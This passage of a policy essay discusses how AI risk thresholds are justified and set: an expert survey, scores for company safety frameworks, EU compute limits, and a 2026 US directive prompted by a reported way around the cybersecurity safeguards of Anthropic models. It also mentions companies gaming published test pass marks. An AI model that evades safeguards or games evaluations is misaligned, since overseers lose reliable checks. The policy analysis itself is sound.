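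The last reply is the hardest to answer, because nobody can sample the worst harms. Regulators could wait for more bisphenol studies, but they can't wait for several engineered pandemics to learn how often AI contributes to them. Reactor engineers partly avoided this problem by counting failed valves, and AI researchers can count laboratory steps or broken rules in closed tests. Those counts still don't give the probability that people intent on harm will complete every step in the real world. The sceptic is right about this, and a body that published such a probability as a finding would be claiming too much. It could defend its line only as a precaution, like the Delaney clause, or as a way to gain time for testing, like a limit on the pace of AI research.

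### Who should choose

Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, draw a very different conclusion from the same lack of agreed limits. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), they argue that companies and AI safety organizations have filled the gap with their own risk tolerances, and that talk of an arms race and existential danger has made those tolerances too lax.

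Their model is Chauncey Starr, an engineer who helped found nuclear risk analysis. Starr suggested that the risk of death from nuclear power should never exceed the everyday risks people already accept, about 100 deaths a year per million people. But he also thought that in a democracy experts should only estimate the risk, and society should decide how much of it to accept, through elected representatives and regulators.

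Khlaaf and West want AI systems in weapons and critical infrastructure to meet the same thresholds as other safety-critical equipment, and to stay out of use unless their makers can show that they do. They count missing evidence against the product, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor count it against a costly restriction. The two pairs disagree about who should bear the burden of proof, and measuring a dose-response curve could not settle that.

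Their standard works best for an AI system with a definite job, such as selecting targets, because engineers can say what would count as a failure. It is harder to apply to a general model that millions of people use for different purposes. With such a model, the danger may come from a user even when the model works exactly as intended.

Specialists broadly agree that companies should not decide alone. For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) questioned 166 experts from universities, government, business and civil society in autumn 2024. The survey came from GovAI, the OECD and researchers at Oxford. Participants rated statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

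| Statement | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Conflicts of interest can influence how people set thresholds | 1.54 |
| Thresholds should have a justification | 1.42 |
| Panels of many interested parties should set them | 1.08 |
| Thresholds should be numbers or ranges of numbers | 0.62 |
| Governments alone should set them | −0.42 |
| AI companies alone should set them | −1.43 |

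They agreed much less about the justification. Threat models got the most support as a basis for capability thresholds (1.05), followed by uplift studies (0.61) and risk thresholds (0.54). Their average rating was exactly zero on whether crossing a risk threshold should automatically block a release. Participants also agreed that reliable methods for estimating risk are lacking (1.23), and that it is unclear which safeguards are adequate for which capabilities (1.13).

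The survey shows that experts want reasons, but not that they have them. It also has a built-in bias, which Schuett and colleagues acknowledge, because asking people to rate 98 statements about thresholds may suggest that thresholds are desirable. Jonas Schuett co-wrote both the survey and the GovAI paper, so they are not independent support for the same ideas.

Companies' own policies fell well short of what the experts wanted. In December 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, from the research group SaferAI, scored 12 of them against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied its best competitor on every criterion would have scored 54%.

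The total scores depend on how SaferAI weighted its criteria, and they measure what companies wrote, not what they did. The gaps on individual criteria are more informative. No company stated the risk it would accept as both a severity and a probability, and none explained how it had chosen that level of risk. xAI gave a severity, more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from certain attacks, but no probability. No company showed that its safeguards would keep the remaining risk below a stated limit. The companies had set limits but had not published enough for anyone else to check them.

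### The lines that governments draw now

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in California and New York. Nobody derived either number from a measured harm, but both serve mainly as filters to decide which developers must do more testing and reporting. Koessler and colleagues recommend using computing thresholds this way. Because the thresholds are public, critics can argue for different numbers, and developers can find out in advance whether a model will exceed them.

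The United States has taken a less open approach. An executive order of June 2, 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their most advanced models before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) puts the period at up to 30 days. The order said it did not authorize mandatory licensing, and Just Security, a law and policy journal, points out that the order invoked no statute that would have allowed such licensing.

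Ten days later, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026) reports that the directive covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees, so the company switched off both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on June 30.

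According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, Anthropic said that the government was worried about a possible way around the safeguards that limit Fable 5's use for some cybersecurity tasks. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. If that account is right, the government judged that a safeguard had failed, and the models had not crossed a capability threshold. The government did not say publicly how strong the safeguard should have been.

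The government may have had good reasons, and even the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, a hostile account from a left-leaning think tank, says the action may have been legitimate. But other developers couldn't tell from the action where the line was. Two weeks after the directive, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. Axios' *AI+ Government* called the result a "shadow AI policy", made through interventions in particular companies without clear rules.

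CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the administration finished its framework in August and did not publish it. The large developers have seen it, but open-source developers were mostly left out of the preview, according to Stan (2026) in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the text. The government declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. An index of the withheld material lists 30 records, including a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026).

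Those seven pages might contain an excellent threshold or no threshold at all. The framework can't meet the test of a defensible limit while its reasons are secret, because outsiders can't dispute them.

International agreements have not filled the gap. On November 9, 2026, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, as The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The signers, including France, Canada, OpenAI and Anthropic, promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share warnings about serious incidents. They set no common risk limits, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

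### Reasons that someone could challenge

Critics of the European limit for bisphenol A could trace it to one mouse study and a few conversion factors because the agency that set the limit had published its calculation. An expert body on AI would have less data, so it would need to be even more explicit about its judgements.

| What the body would publish | What a critic could then dispute |
|---|---|
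| The harm, and the steps that lead to it | Whether attackers would really take those steps |
| The test, the number of runs and the computing budget | Whether a model could pass by luck, or fail for lack of computing power |
| The evidence that passing makes the harm more likely, with every guess marked as one | Whether better evidence points the other way |
| The risk it will accept, and who chose it | Whether that person or body had the right to choose |
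| The safeguards the line triggers, with their cost | Whether something cheaper would work as well |
| A review date, and the findings that would move the line | Whether the body kept its word |

A rule might require stronger safeguards once a model completes a simulated attack on a company network. The body setting the rule could say that it chose this point because earlier models never finished the attack, that it has no estimate of how many real attacks will follow, and that it considers even a few successful attacks worse than the burden of the safeguards. It could promise to raise the threshold if models that pass the test fail against networks with ordinary defences. A developer who thought the rule too strict could then test its model against such networks.

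Test questions should stay private. Those about biological weapons could contain information that helps an attacker, and developers could train their models on any that were published. Reviewers with security clearance could check them. The body could still publish its reasons for the line, the risk it accepted and the cost of the safeguards, because these would not help anyone build a weapon. Publishing the pass mark would give companies a score to stay just below, so the body would have to keep changing the questions and check that the new ones are as hard as the old.
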